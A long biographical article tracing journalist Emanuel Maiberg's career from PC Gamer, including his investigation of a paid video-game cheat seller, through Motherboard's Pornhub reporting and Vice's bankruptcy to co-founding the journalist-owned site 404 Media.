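# Emanuel Maiberg: his career from games journalism and Motherboard to 404 Media

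## Writing about video games, to 2015

Emanuel Maiberg is an American technology journalist who co-founded the technology news site 404 Media. He began as a video game writer. From 2016 to 2023 he worked at Motherboard, Vice Media's science and technology site, where he became executive editor. Vice Media filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and in August of that year Maiberg launched 404 Media with three Motherboard colleagues, Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox.

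Some terms come up throughout his later work. A journalist-owned publication, such as 404 Media, belongs to the reporters who work there, with no outside investor or parent company. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing material. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated material that people publish in bulk, usually to earn money from attention.

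Maiberg has a B.A. from California College of the Arts in the San Francisco Bay Area. He worked as an editorial assistant at Inside Network, a research and media company, and freelanced for The Atlantic, the games outlets IGN and GamePro, the technology publications Mashable and Macworld, and J Weekly, a Bay Area Jewish newspaper. *Motherboard exec editor Maiberg to depart* (Ahmed, 2023), a short notice published by the trade site Talking Biz News as he was leaving Vice Media, lists these early jobs without dates, so their order is uncertain.

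Maiberg's work can be dated more firmly at PC Gamer, a magazine and website about games for personal computers. PC Gamer's *Amnesia Fortnight*, a topic page about an event at the game studio Double Fine, credits him with a news item on the release date of the studio's game Hack 'n' Slash. PC Gamer's *All content archive* (2013) dates that item to 10 December 2013. By February 2014 he was writing regularly. PC Gamer's *Emanuel Maiberg*, the site's running list of his articles, includes pieces from that month on the winding down of Irrational Games, the studio behind BioShock, and on a $60 shortcut to level 90 in World of Warcraft.

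Maiberg published often at PC Gamer. His bylines match at least 28 of the 351 articles in the site's *All content archive* (2014) for April 2014, about 8% of what it published that month. Nearly all of them are short news items about trailers, patches, release dates and oddities, such as a full-scale replica of Denmark in Minecraft. A typical example is *Call of Duty switches to 3-year development cycle, next game from Sledgehammer*, a three-paragraph item from February. Maiberg reported that Activision, the publisher, would keep releasing a Call of Duty game every year but rotate the work among three studios instead of two, giving each studio three years per game. He noted that the company had not said whether the smaller studios that had been helping out would now be free to make something else.

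### The cheating investigation

On 30 April 2014, PC Gamer ran two of Maiberg's usual news items and a much longer piece by him, *Hacks! An investigation into the million-dollar business of video game cheating*. It grew out of a row he had covered in February over Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), which the games company Valve uses to detect cheating in Counter-Strike and dozens of other games on its Steam store. Reddit users had noticed that VAC was checking players' DNS caches, which record the internet addresses a computer has recently looked up, and suspected Valve of reading their browsing history.

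Gabe Newell, Valve's head, denied on Reddit that Steam's anti-cheat system, VAC, reported users' browser histories. PC Gamer and other trade press carried his explanation. MCV's *Valve denies Steam anti cheat system reports users browser histories* quoted his post, which said that people who write cheats have trouble getting cheaters to pay. They therefore build in digital rights management (DRM) that contacts the seller's server to confirm payment. Newell said VAC looked for traces of that server only after it had found the cheat itself. He said 570 cheaters faced bans as a result, according to DSOGaming's *Gabe Newell*. Maiberg had known that cheats existed, but he was shocked that enough people paid for them to make copy protection worthwhile, and he decided to become a customer.

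Maiberg found one of the larger sellers through Google and gave it the pseudonym "Ultra Cheats" to protect the people he spoke to there. He paid $10.95 through PayPal for a month of cheats for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a team shooting game in which a few milliseconds can decide a round. He also got access to members-only forums, round-the-clock support by voice chat, and a loader program that checked in with the seller's DRM server. Following the instructions, he switched off Windows' built-in virus protection. He then bought a new copy of the game on a fresh Steam account under the name "Perry C. Gamble" and joined a match.

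The wallhack drew bright red boxes around opponents so that Maiberg could see them through solid walls. The aimbot moved his aim onto opponents automatically, and a companion feature fired the weapon as soon as the cursor was over a target. Maiberg found the wallhack far more useful, and admitted that it was perhaps the most fun he had had with Counter-Strike in years. He wasn't dominating matches, but he was getting more than one kill in a round again. Then he turned on the automatic aiming and firing to see how far he could push it. The other players voted him out of one match, and VAC banned the account halfway through the next, about two hours after he had started. Such bans are usually permanent, so he would have had to buy another $15 copy of the game on another account to continue.

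Maiberg's first source inside the business was a customer service representative he called "Zero", who at first took him for an ordinary buyer. Zero told him what the site earned, and compared the rush of cheating to the one he used to get from defacing websites. He said it wouldn't matter to him if he met a cheater in a game, since the cheater was "probably one of our customers". At the end of their talk, Zero demanded $25 that Maiberg had never promised, and advised Maiberg not to use the information against him.

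Maiberg spent several weeks on the forums after the ban and learned little until he said he was writing for PC Gamer. That led him to "Slayer", the site's manager and lead coder, who wanted an editor's email as proof and would talk only by text, joined by a second administrator, "Prophet". The two said that the coders who supplied the cheats, whom Slayer called vendors, took about half of the profits. They said managers and support staff got smaller amounts, and the rest went to an "ownership entity" that neither would discuss. Maiberg wrote that he could not rule out that the entity was made up and that Slayer and Prophet were the owners.

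### What the seller earned

Zero based his figure of $1.25 million a year on the number of paying users online at any given time, not on financial accounts. Most of these users, like Maiberg, were paying $10.95 a month for cheats for one game, while some paid more for a package covering several.

At $10.95 a month, a membership costs $131.40 a year. Zero's figure of $1.25 million would require about 9,500 people paying every month of the year, or somewhat fewer if many of them bought the more expensive package.

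Maiberg countered that claim in PC Gamer with his own count. On 20 March, more than 2,500 members logged into the site's forums, nearly all of them publicly labelled as paying customers. At a rounded $10 a month each, 2,500 members would pay $300,000 a year. That is the only figure in the story based on something a reporter could look up, and it is about a quarter of what Zero claimed.

This estimate is probably too low, because a single day's logins miss everyone who paid that month but didn't visit the forum that day. It also leaves out a separate site in Brazil and the resellers who sold the same cheats under other names for a share of the price. With those included, and with almost 150,000 registered members, an unknown number of them active, Maiberg thought it "not hard to imagine" the business passing a million dollars. But both calculations could also be too high, because they assume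 that customers keep paying for twelve months, and Maiberg himself lost his account and his interest within the first month.

Zero's estimate of the site's income is open to doubt, because he was low in the organisation, had a day job, and had been willing to invent a $25 debt. Slayer, a manager, was in a better position to know, and he called Zero's number only a little inflated. His view carries some weight because he worried about handing legal ammunition to the site's enemies, which gave him every reason to play the income down. He declined to give the number of active users, which would have settled the matter. Zero's claim is at least possible, given what Bohemia Interactive, the studio behind the shooter DayZ, believed about the market. It thought about 1% of online players would pay to cheat. Counter-Strike: Global Offensive had 2.5 million players the month before, so 1% would be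 25,000 potential customers for that game alone, and Ultra Cheats sold cheats for other games too. The site probably took in at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and a million is plausible, though no documents prove it.

The two figures explain why one summary of the story didn't match its own headline. Slashdot's *The Million-Dollar Business of Video Game Cheating* (2014), which an anonymous reader submitted to the technology discussion site on the day the story was published, kept the million dollars in its headline but reported that a single site took in $300,000 a year. It used Maiberg's forum count but left out Zero's estimate and the caveats about Brazil and the resellers, so it presented a rough minimum as fact.

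### How game companies fight back

To get the developers' side, Maiberg spoke to John Gibson, president of Tripwire Interactive, the studio behind Killing Floor and Rising Storm. Gibson also made him prove that he wrote for PC Gamer. A hacker with a convincing blog had once posed as a games journalist to get early copies of Tripwire's games and build cheats for them.

Gibson saw little use in legal action. Most sellers operate from Russia, China or other places where extradition is doubtful (Ultra Cheats was registered in Beijing), and Tripwire would have to hire a lawyer in each country. He said police don't care much about cheat sellers compared with a diamond theft. Bans don't stop all cheaters, because some treat them as a running cost. When a Tripwire game drops to $3 in a sale, they buy ten copies on ten accounts and switch to the next account each time one is banned.

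That leaves the developer to manage the problem. Tripwire ran two rival anti-cheat programs, VAC and PunkBuster, because they work differently. It also closed loopholes in its own code. When Red Orchestra 2 first came out, the company's servers largely accepted whatever a player's computer reported, so a cheat could register a headshot from the far side of the map. An update made the server check that the target had been roughly where the shot supposedly landed, and ignore the hit if not. Volunteers who run game servers could also ban a suspect on sight, take screenshots of what that player was seeing, and send the evidence to Tripwire and a shared database of cheaters. Gibson thought all this worked very well, having met about two hackers in more than 1,275 hours of play.

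That number covers only the cheaters Gibson noticed. In the last part of the story, also in PC Gamer, Slayer divided his customers into "rage" cheaters, who use everything the software offers and get caught, and "closet" cheaters, who hide it. One forum member said he had cheated for over 250 hours on the same Steam account by playing as he normally would, except that he could see through walls. Such a player can also evade systems that look for suspicious statistics and the volunteers who review recordings of Counter-Strike matches. Slayer called the scanning program PunkBuster "basically defeated". When a scanning program detected one of the site's cheats, the seller withdrew the cheat and usually had it working again within hours, or days at most.

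Slayer was selling something, and nobody had counted the hidden cheaters, so Maiberg's own guarantee to readers that they had met far more cheaters than they thought goes further than his evidence. He was more careful about why people cheat. Prophet, who was over 50 and had a serious visual impairment, said he had started cheating to play with his children and could not keep up without the red boxes. Maiberg concluded from this and similar accounts that the best defence was to make cheating feel unnecessary, through better matching of players by skill or a handicap system like those in some fighting games. He conceded that this would do nothing about the rage cheaters, but it might take customers away from the sellers.

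The story drew about a hundred comments on Slashdot. One reader joked about being in the wrong business, and another objected to Gibson's anger, saying that he himself had learned to program by hacking games as a child. PC Gamer listed the investigation among its favourite stories of 2014.

### Reviews and previews, 2014 and 2015

After the investigation Maiberg went back to daily news, and his coverage gradually widened to include law and money. He wrote about the trade secrets lawsuit that ZeniMax, a games publisher, brought against the virtual reality company Oculus, and about Kickstarter's new terms for projects that fail. Later in 2014 he also reviewed Early Access games, which studios sell while still building them, for PC Gamer. His reviews could be blunt. In one that PC Gamer lists, he wrote that Planetary Annihilation had finally left Early Access but didn't feel like it.

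By 2015 much of Maiberg's output was previews, which are reports on unfinished games that publishers let journalists try, usually under supervision. In PC Gamer's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 3 preview*, he wrote that the developer, Treyarch, never mentioned the previous game in the series during a two-hour presentation and insisted that its jetpack soldiers were different. Maiberg called the distinction silly and said that movement in the two games was very similar, though better in the new one. He told readers that he had played on a PlayStation 4 because there was no PC version to try, and that his hopes for the story mode were based on a single level and the studio's promises. Engadget's *'Call of Duty: Black Ops 3' is fast, frantic and adds a co-op campaign*, dated 26 April 2015, made the same comparison and also described the new controls as better.

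Maiberg still names this work as his starting point. "I come from games media," he said on a podcast in September 2024, adding that he had written about games "for years and years". *The Ups And Downs Of Growing An Independent News Site* (Grayson, 2024), published on the games site Aftermath, includes the exchange. The dated PC Gamer articles span about sixteen months, so he was presumably also counting the earlier freelance work. In May 2016 he joined Motherboard as a weekend editor.

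## Reporter and editor at Motherboard, 2016 to 2023

In his seven years at Motherboard, Maiberg was weekend editor, news editor, managing editor and executive editor, according to Ahmed, who gives a start date only for the first post. An undated staff list on Motherboard's site shows him as managing editor, with Koebler already editor-in-chief, Cox a senior staff writer and Cole a staff writer. The list has 22 people, including editors in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Brazil and France.

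Executive editor is the better-supported title for Maiberg at the end of his time at Motherboard, though some later accounts call him a former senior editor. Ahmed, who was writing for a site that tracks such moves when Maiberg left, did not list senior editor among Maiberg's positions. Cole was a senior editor, according to Hachette Australia's author page *Samantha Cole*, so the mistake may come from accounts that describe the two together.

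An executive editor usually ranks just below the editor-in-chief. At a site like Motherboard, the job generally means choosing and assigning stories, editing the difficult ones and managing the other editors. Maiberg later complained about budgets and staffing, which suggests he dealt with those too.

Readers see little of this editing work, because a byline normally credits the reporter and not the editor. For example, Cole brought deepfake nudes to wide attention at Motherboard, and the credit for that reporting is hers, whatever Maiberg did on those stories as an editor. He later wrote about deepfakes at length at 404 Media. His most consequential bylines at Motherboard were on stories about Pornhub that he wrote with Cole.

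### Pornhub and Girls Do Porn

Girls Do Porn was a San Diego company that filmed young women having sex and sold subscriptions to the videos. By mid-2019, 22 of the women were suing it for fraud. Many said the company had promised to sell the videos only on DVD, to private collectors in Australia and New Zealand, and had then put them online. Local reporters had already covered the lawsuit. Maiberg and Cole examined the role of Pornhub, one of the most visited websites in the world, where Girls Do Porn was an official partner with its own channel.

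Their Vice article *How Pornhub Enables Doxing and Harassment*, published on 16 July 2019, reported that the channel had drawn more than 677 million views in eight years and ranked about 20th on the site. Pornhub was still making money from the company's videos a month before the fraud trial began, using them to sell its premium membership at $9.99 a month.

Maiberg and Cole worked from court filings, Pornhub's terms of use, and an interview with a woman who had appeared in Girls Do Porn videos but was not part of the lawsuit. Like the plaintiffs, she said the company had told her it would sell the videos on DVD in another country. She had not heard of the lawsuit until Motherboard contacted her, so her account is a useful check on those of the plaintiffs, who shared lawyers and stood to win damages. Some of the figures came only from the plaintiffs' attorney, John O'Brien. He said his team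 had spoken to more than 100 women with similar experiences, out of about 400 who appeared on Girls Do Porn, and that Pornhub still hosted videos of at least 11 of the women in the case.

Doxing, the term in the headline, means publishing someone's private details, such as a real name, without their consent. The women did not give their real names on camera, but Pornhub users revealed some of those names, and Maiberg and Cole found that this was still happening during the lawsuit. People on other sites collected photographs from the women's social media accounts. One plaintiff said in court documents that harassment had driven her out of college and then out of a job.

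Another Pornhub partner gave the reporters a copy of the contract that premium partners sign. Pornhub could have acted without waiting for a verdict because, according to Vice, the contract and the terms of use both allowed it to take down any video whenever it wanted, and either side could end the partnership for any reason.

Pornhub did not answer the specific questions about doxing. Corey Price, a Pornhub vice president, said the company condemned unauthorised uploads and encouraged users to report them through a removal form. This hardly addressed the complaint, since Girls Do Porn was uploading the videos itself, as a Pornhub partner, and claimed that the women had signed away their rights to them. Aaron Sadock, Girls Do Porn's attorney, said its standard contract let it promote films on other sites and that he was confident the contract would hold up at trial. Katelyn Bowden, who ran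 a group campaigning against revenge porn, said Pornhub's moderators usually responded to takedown requests, while Girls Do Porn had not cooperated at all.

Sadock's confidence proved misplaced on 2 January 2020, when the 22 women won $12.775 million in damages and the rights to the videos they appeared in. By then the FBI had arrested two of the men behind the company on sex trafficking charges, and Pornhub had removed the channel, as Cole and Maiberg reported on 14 October 2019. The arrests probably did more than their investigation to bring about the removal, which came in the same month as the arrests but three months after the investigation.

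Taking down the channel did not stop other people from uploading copies. Pornhub relied partly on fingerprinting, in which software computes a signature for a banned video and checks new uploads against it. In *Pornhub Doesn't Care*, published on 6 February 2020, Cole and Maiberg reported that editing a video could defeat the check. Input cited the finding ten months later in *Pornhub changes core policies in response to child exploitation allegations*.

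The policies were those of MindGeek, Pornhub's parent company. In December 2020 it stopped unverified users from uploading, banned most downloads, and said it had added a team of moderators to look for illegal material that the software and existing staff missed. It then removed nearly 10 million videos from unverified users, according to *Pornhub purges millions of videos from unverified users* (Patriquin, 2020), a news briefing that credited the story to Motherboard.

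Both Input and Patriquin connected these changes to a New York Times column about abuse on the site, published that month. Input also noted that Visa and Mastercard had begun investigating the column's allegations, and thought money would explain MindGeek's decision better than conscience. Motherboard had documented a weakness in Pornhub's moderation ten months before the company overhauled it, but crediting Maiberg and Cole with the changes would probably overstate their role.

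On 17 December 2020, a day after 40 women sued MindGeek, Maiberg and Cole reported that free porn sites were removing Girls Do Porn videos. MindGeek settled that lawsuit in 2021 on undisclosed terms. In December 2023 the company, by then called Aylo, admitted to profiting from sex trafficking, which bears out the central point of the July 2019 investigation. It agreed to pay a $1.8 million fine, compensate victims and accept outside reviews of its moderation for three years, in exchange for deferred prosecution.

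### The essay on The Last of Us Part II

Maiberg still wrote about games at Vice. In July 2020 he published *The Not So Hidden Israeli Politics of ‘The Last of Us Part II’*, an essay on a zombie game by the studio Naughty Dog. Much of the game takes place in Seattle, decades after society has collapsed. A militia called the Wolves has driven out the military government and is now at war with a religious sect, whose members it calls Scars.

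Maiberg, who grew up in Israel, recognised in this the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as many Israelis explain it. He compared the Wolves to the Zionist groups that fought British rule, and the Scars to an Israeli caricature of Palestinians as religious fanatics who are devoted to a martyr, are willing to die, and use secret routes to get around their enemy's patrols. He put a screenshot of the walls around the game's Seattle next to a photograph of Israel's West Bank barrier to show how alike they were.

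He objected to the "cycle of violence" in which the game traps the Wolves and the Scars, as though they were equally guilty and equally powerful. He did not accuse the game of flattering the Wolves, who torture people and whose leader wants to annihilate the Scars. When the fighting in the real conflict dies down, he wrote, one side goes back to living freely while the other goes back to living under occupation. He argued that calling this a cycle helps the side that can live with things as they are, and makes the conflict look like a product of human nature, so nobody has to look for a solution.

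Maiberg's best evidence came from Neil Druckmann, the game's co-director and co-writer, who spent part of his childhood in the West Bank. Druckmann had told the Washington Post that the theme of revenge went back to a video of a mob killing two Israeli soldiers in Ramallah in 2000. Time's *Why The Last of Us’ Connection to the the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* also quoted him as saying that the game's fight over land had "obvious similarities to stuff that happens in the West Bank". The parallel is well supported, though some of Maiberg's specific comparisons are weaker. He saw the Scars' bridges between skyscrapers as an upside-down version of Palestinian tunnels, but outnumbered fighters have secret routes in many stories.

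The claim that the game takes an Israeli view of the conflict is harder to support. Maiberg pointed to a scene in an abandoned synagogue, which refers to the Holocaust three times in about 20 minutes and presents Jewish identity almost entirely as survival. The scene does give Jewish history a place that Palestinian history doesn't get. But it is a small part of a game that lasts more than 30 hours, and the argument depends more on the caricature of the Scars.

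Maiberg also rejected Druckmann's idea that intense hatred is universal. He had watched the Ramallah video too, and had not wanted revenge. He suggested that one could feel compassion, or ask why the soldiers had to drive into the West Bank at all. The Forward's *How the Israel-Hamas war could affect ‘The Last of Us’ Season 2* describes the two men as reservists who had entered the city by accident, a detail Maiberg left out. His broader point still holds, because one person who reacts differently is enough to show that the hatred isn't universal. He still called the game an "incredible journey" that came from an emotionally honest place.

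The essay drew new attention after HBO turned the games into a television series. Time and the Forward discussed it, and the Jewish Currents podcast *On the Nose* listed it among the articles mentioned in an episode about the show. The Mary Sue, a pop culture site, called it "interesting, if cynical", and noted that Maiberg had made the same complaint about the game.

### The bankruptcy of Vice Media

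Vice Media was once valued at $5.7 billion, according to the entertainment trade site TheWrap. In May 2019 it folded Motherboard and several of its other websites into one central site and raised $250 million in debt from George Soros and other investors. A year later it announced more than 150 layoffs. Its revenue in 2022 was about $600 million, $100 million short of its target.

Vice began looking for a buyer in January 2023. Its chief executive left in February, and in April the company cancelled its nightly news programme and laid off dozens of people. On 15 May it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision.

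The buyers were a group of Vice's own lenders, led by Fortress Investment Group. They first proposed a credit bid of $225 million, meaning they would pay by cancelling debt Vice owed them. In June, before the planned auction, Vice accepted an increased offer of $350 million, about 6% of its old valuation. The sale closed that August.

Motherboard lost its two most senior editors almost immediately. Ahmed reported on 2 August that Maiberg would leave in the coming weeks, while TheWrap reported that Maiberg and Koebler both left at the start of the month. Cole and Cox left as well. In February 2024, under the new owners, Vice announced several hundred more layoffs and said it would stop publishing on Vice.com. In May it announced a joint venture to relaunch its websites, including Motherboard.

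### Maiberg on Vice's management

Maiberg described this period to Grayson and the other hosts of the Aftermath podcast in 2024, calling Vice "very dysfunctional". He said Motherboard's editors kept asking what their budget and targets were, but never got a clear annual budget. By his account, they beat the goals they did get, hoping to hire people instead of laying them off. He thought this was why Motherboard lasted longer than other parts of the company and still had a bigger staff towards the end.

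This is plausible, but Maiberg also said in the same conversation that a team at Vice could sell a big advertising deal, meet all its goals, and still have to lay off five people because of a problem in an unrelated part of the business. If so, good results offered limited protection, and Motherboard's survival may have owed something to luck or to its reputation. Motherboard didn't escape the cuts either. Gita Jackson, one of the hosts, recalled losing a job at Vice on a Zoom call with Koebler, taken in an airport, and said they both cried. Jackson didn't blame Koebler, and attributed the decision to an executive elsewhere balancing the numbers.

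Other evidence supports his broader complaint. In April 2023, the company's union objected that managers had announced layoffs by livestream, with no chance for staff to respond. During the bankruptcy, Vice drew criticism for paying executives generously while it cut jobs and left bills unpaid. Maiberg's example of a $700,000 bonus for an executive "that does nothing" is harder to assess because he named neither the person nor the year. He and the hosts also joked about layoffs that followed a failed deal in Saudi Arabia. Vice did have business there, including a music festival in 2020 and an office in Riyadh, but Maiberg added "or something like that", so his account seems more a caricature of how the company worked than a report of a particular deal. Nobody from Vice's management took part in the conversation.

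Maiberg believed that he and his colleagues could have made Motherboard work if Vice had let them run it. He compared his years there to flying as a passenger, which he dislikes because he can't control the plane, and said that at 404 Media he was in the cockpit.

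## Founding and running 404 Media, 2023 to 2026

404 Media went online on 22 August 2023, three weeks after Vice closed its sale to its lenders, as The Daily Beast noted. Maiberg, Koebler, Cole and Cox had resigned from Motherboard to start it, and they named it after the error code a browser shows when it can't find a page. Cole said Vice's bankruptcy filings were part of the inspiration. In the Columbia Journalism Review article *404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism* (2024), she said the filings showed several executives collecting large bonuses while she and her colleagues were "scraping by" to pay freelancers. The founders modeled 404 Media on two other journalist-owned publications, the sports site Defector and the New York local news site Hell Gate.

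The four founders each put in about $1,000, which paid for a web address, email accounts, publishing software and a few other things, according to a first-anniversary post by 404 Media (2024). They lived on their savings. They used off-the-shelf technology, running the site on Ghost, an open-source publishing system, with an add-on called Outpost, and taking payments through Stripe. They later told other journalists that they could do the same with very little technical knowledge.

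In their launch post, the founders of 404 Media argued that new media companies fail because of the pursuit of growth at any cost, venture capital invested at absurd valuations, and above all overheads such as expensive offices, executives' salaries and consultants, rather than a lack of readers or revenue. Their alternative was to "pay journalists to do journalism". Maiberg's own launch statement, which TheWrap published, focused on the reporting, promising to go where others wouldn't and to talk to people others overlook.

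The launch post probably understated the importance of revenue. In an April 2025 update on its finances, 404 Media (2025) recalled a call soon after the pandemic began in which Vice executives told staff that traffic was higher than ever but the department was millions of dollars behind its advertising goals. Pay cuts and mass layoffs followed. The story supports the founders' complaint about management, since Motherboard's writers and editors had no control over ad sales, but it also shows that a large audience doesn't always bring in enough money.

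CJR reported that the four owners of 404 Media meet each month to review the company's earnings and decide what they can afford to spend, including on their own salaries. They have no parent company that could lay them off to fix a problem elsewhere in the business or cover their losses in a bad year.

### Subscriptions and advertising

A subscription cost $10 a month or $100 a year at launch. Everything was free for the first week or so. The founders planned to put some articles behind a paywall after that, though never those that relied mainly on public records. But they kept almost everything free for the first five months because they wanted to reach as many people as possible.

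Subscribers therefore pay partly for extras. By November 2026 these included ad-free articles, the right to comment, the founders' weekly column Behind the Blog, and the FOIA Forum, an online session that teaches people to file Freedom of Information Act requests. Cox (2026) listed them in *Support CYBER JOURNALISM With Our Cyber Monday Sale*, which offered 25% off an annual subscription.

404 Media sought advertising, unlike Defector, which had largely stopped running ads by its second year. In October 2023 it began showing programmatic ads, which automated systems place on web pages, through the sales company BuySellAds. It also sold space directly to a PR agency and to DeleteMe, a data protection service, with BuySellAds taking a cut. Koebler said in Marketing Brew's *How new tech publication 404 Media is pitching itself to advertisers* (2023) that he had seen advertising bring in "very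 real money" at Vice.

This was slightly awkward for a newsroom that investigates surveillance and data collection. Koebler acknowledged the less savoury side of programmatic ads, which brought in a very small part of the company's revenue, and said he didn't think they were its future. Many brands also avoid appearing next to stories about sex or crime, which 404 Media covers often. In January 2024, it had no newsletter sponsor for that month or February.

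On 12 February 2024, Nieman Journalism Lab, a Harvard site about the news business, reported that 404 Media was profitable after six months (Tameez, 2024, *Six months in, journalist-owned tech publication 404 Media is profitable*). The founders gave no revenue figures, but they had each recovered the $1,000 they had put in, according to *404 Media Says It Is Profitable Six Months In*, MediaPost's summary of the Nieman report.

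The company had only $4,000 to recover, and its early profit may have been possible partly because the founders were living on savings. Koebler said in CJR that April that he had stopped "crushing" his savings every month and was getting to the point where the company's income could pay his rent. By September the founders seem to have been earning proper salaries, since Grayson joked that Aftermath hoped one day to afford "real grown-up salaries" like theirs.

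The founders have not published a subscriber count and declined to give CJR one. In April 2025 they wrote that "thousands" of individual subscribers supplied the vast majority of revenue, with smaller amounts from sources including advertising and merchandise. "Thousands" implies at least two thousand subscribers, who would bring in $200,000 a year at the full annual price, before fees and discounts. That would be little money to cover four salaries, freelancers and lawyers, so the actual number is probably well above two thousand.

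In the same update, the founders admitted that growth had slowed and might stop or reverse if the economy worsened. Some readers who cancelled said they had lost their jobs or expected to. The founders said they were still in a strong position because they had spent cautiously and had no investors expecting a return. Koebler (2026) was more upbeat in August 2026, when the company turned three. He wrote in *Behind the Blog* that it had not been clear at the start that the business would work, and that it was now "extremely working". He gave no figures in the part of the column that non-subscribers can read.

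### Getting found by readers

In January 2024, 404 Media began requiring readers to register with an email address to read most of its articles. The founders had found AI-written copies of their stories on spam sites, some of which ranked above the originals in Google's search results. Maiberg told Nieman Lab that AI content mills were "gaming the system" to get more views than the reporting they were ripping off. He thought the public had an interest in knowing what Google and the content mills were doing to the health of information online.

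Registration makes it harder for a program to copy articles automatically, though whoever runs the program can register too. The founders also wanted a way to reach readers that didn't depend on Google or a social network. In *We Need Your Email Address*, Koebler (2024) said they had been sheepish about asking for addresses but now thought it essential to keeping the site running. Free readers would get the day's biggest story by email, and the founders hoped some of them would eventually pay. Three months later, Koebler told CJR that some were doing so.

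In October 2024, 404 Media's advertising page listed a reach of more than 75,000 people for its daily newsletter and nearly 90,000 for its Friday newsletter. The company published these figures to attract advertisers, and they don't show how many recipients paid.

On 4 November 2024, Roush (2024) reported in *Wired strikes partnership with 404 Media* that Wired would co-publish two of 404 Media's articles a month. The site's founders stressed that they remained fully independent and said they hoped some of Wired's readers would subscribe. Several of their former Vice colleagues already worked at Wired. The first shared story was Cox's investigation of infostealers, a type of malware behind breaches at some important US companies. By August 2025, the two newsrooms had also reported a few investigations together.

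404 Media had already won the 2024 Award for Fearless Journalism from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, according to the Computer History Museum's speaker biography of Jason Koebler. The founders wrote that August that their biggest challenge was getting discovered. They had needed outside help to fix problems with how Google indexed the site, and they complained that search engines were putting AI answers on their own home pages. The founders said that personal recommendations worked best, and in April 2025 they began offering merchandise to readers who got friends to sign up for the newsletter. They admitted, though, that they couldn't really tell where new subscribers came from.

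### The Texas subpoena

In June 2024 Cox reported on a leaked Google database that covered six years of potential privacy and security problems inside the company. 404 Media did not publish the whole database because it contained personal information about potentially thousands of Google customers and employees. On 22 October Texas subpoenaed a copy, along with communications and documents from Cox's reporting. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, wanted them for his 2022 lawsuit accusing Google of collecting the biometric data of millions of Texans without their consent. 404 Media was not a party to that case.

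The subpoena threatened the company with contempt of court if it refused. Its lawyers objected on 6 December, calling the demand "oppressive". They relied mainly on California's shield law, which protects journalists from having to hand over sources and unpublished material. They said the law applied because 404 Media, whose legal name is Dark Mode LLC, is a California company. They also cited the First Amendment and the California constitution, according to Techdirt's *Ken Paxton’s Subpoena To 404 Media*. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, which records legal threats to journalists, reviewed the filing and noted that it also invoked Texas law.

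The founders made the dispute public three days later. In a statement quoted in *Tech site objects to Texas AG subpoena* (Roush, 2024), they accused Paxton of trying to turn 404 Media into "an arm of law enforcement". Techdirt went further and called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation, since Paxton could have asked Google for the database. That suspicion is reasonable, but his motive remains uncertain, because a state suing Google might also want another copy to check whether Google had handed over everything.

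In their second-anniversary post in August 2025, 404 Media's founders wrote that the company had "successfully fought off" the subpoena with its lawyer's help. They called the fight expensive and said subscribers' money had made it possible, but did not say how much it cost or when it ended. The Tracker's entry ends with the objection of 6 December and records no ruling. Paxton may no longer have needed the material after May 2025, when Texas announced a $1.375 billion settlement with Google, as Casady (2025) reported in *Texas Reaches $1.375B Settlement with Google in Data Privacy Suits*. Nothing suggests that 404 Media gave up the database.

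The company has since sued Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for a copy of a $2 million spyware contract. It and the Freedom of the Press Foundation also sued the Department of Homeland Security for a copy of an agreement that gives ICE the personal data of nearly 80 million Medicaid patients, according to 404 Media's *Announcements*.

### The podcast

Maiberg co-hosts the weekly 404 Media Podcast with the other three founders. The main episode is free, with ads, on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube. Paid subscribers get an ad-free private feed with bonus material every week, plus extra episodes, including one in which the founders respond to the best reader comments. The founders said in 2025 that some listeners never read the site.

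Some of the bonus material is about the business. In 404 Media's *One Year Anniversary Subscriber Bonanza*, the founders discussed subscriber numbers, what readers valued and what they wanted to do next. They had declined to give CJR subscriber numbers four months earlier, so they seem more willing to share them with paying subscribers.

The founders released a podcast episode every week in their first year, 53 in all, and hired an audio engineer towards the end of that year. In 2025 they recorded an episode in front of an audience at their anniversary party in Brooklyn, and in 2026 they held the live recording as a separate evening event.

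The taping took place on 3 September 2026 at the Greene Space, a venue in New York run by the public radio station WNYC. The programme that 404 Media posted for ticket buyers gave the founders 45 minutes to talk about their third year and their plans. Two regular contributors followed after an interval, Matthew Gault on resistance to AI data centres and Becky Ferreira on the year's best science. People elsewhere could watch a livestream. The first question drawn from a box of audience questions was whether we are going to be okay. Cole (2026), in *We Are Going to Be Okay*, wrote that it was complicated, but that evenings like this made the answer feel like yes. The taping and a party the next night both sold out, with DeleteMe as sponsor.

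### Maiberg's share of the work

The founders share the work of running the company in addition to reporting. As of August 2025, Maiberg still handled customer support. Koebler packed and mailed the merchandise, Cole organised events, and Cox managed the podcast, fixed technical problems and worked with one of the advertising partners. Maiberg was also one of two contacts for universities and companies that wanted group subscriptions. In the site's second year, he gave a journalism training in Costa Rica.

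Maiberg told Grayson in September 2024 that doing everything wasn't "that bad". It wasn't fun, and it was less rewarding than publishing an article and seeing it have an effect. But after Vice, he was relieved to know exactly how much money was coming in and going out. The founders still had to make hard decisions and have difficult conversations about money, but he said that if they made mistakes, they would at least own them and know what had happened.

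Maiberg already considered the company a big success by then, and said failure was "no longer a possibility". That was too confident for a business barely a year old. A few weeks before, the founders had written more cautiously that one good year didn't guarantee the company would last. Maiberg was less sure about the workload. He said the four had sprinted through the first year, using all the energy they had and more, and now needed a pace they could keep up without "killing ourselves and each other". He admitted that he didn't have a good answer for how to do that.

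Margot Susca, a journalism professor at American University who studies the economics of news, had raised a related doubt in CJR. She said the best journalists in the world may know nothing about running a company, which is why news organisations have traditionally given the business side to other people. She was still cautiously optimistic, and thought a worker-owned site more likely to last than one owned by private equity. The founders' record so far supports her optimism, though it covers only three years.

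Jules Roscoe, who had also worked at Motherboard, became 404 Media's first paid fellow in spring 2024. By August 2025 Ferreira was writing a Saturday science newsletter, Gault was covering the military and AI, Case Harts was running the social media accounts part-time, and Rosie Thomas was the intern. The founders also took their first break that year. But the chores were taking more of their time as the company grew, and they were considering when to pay someone else to do them.

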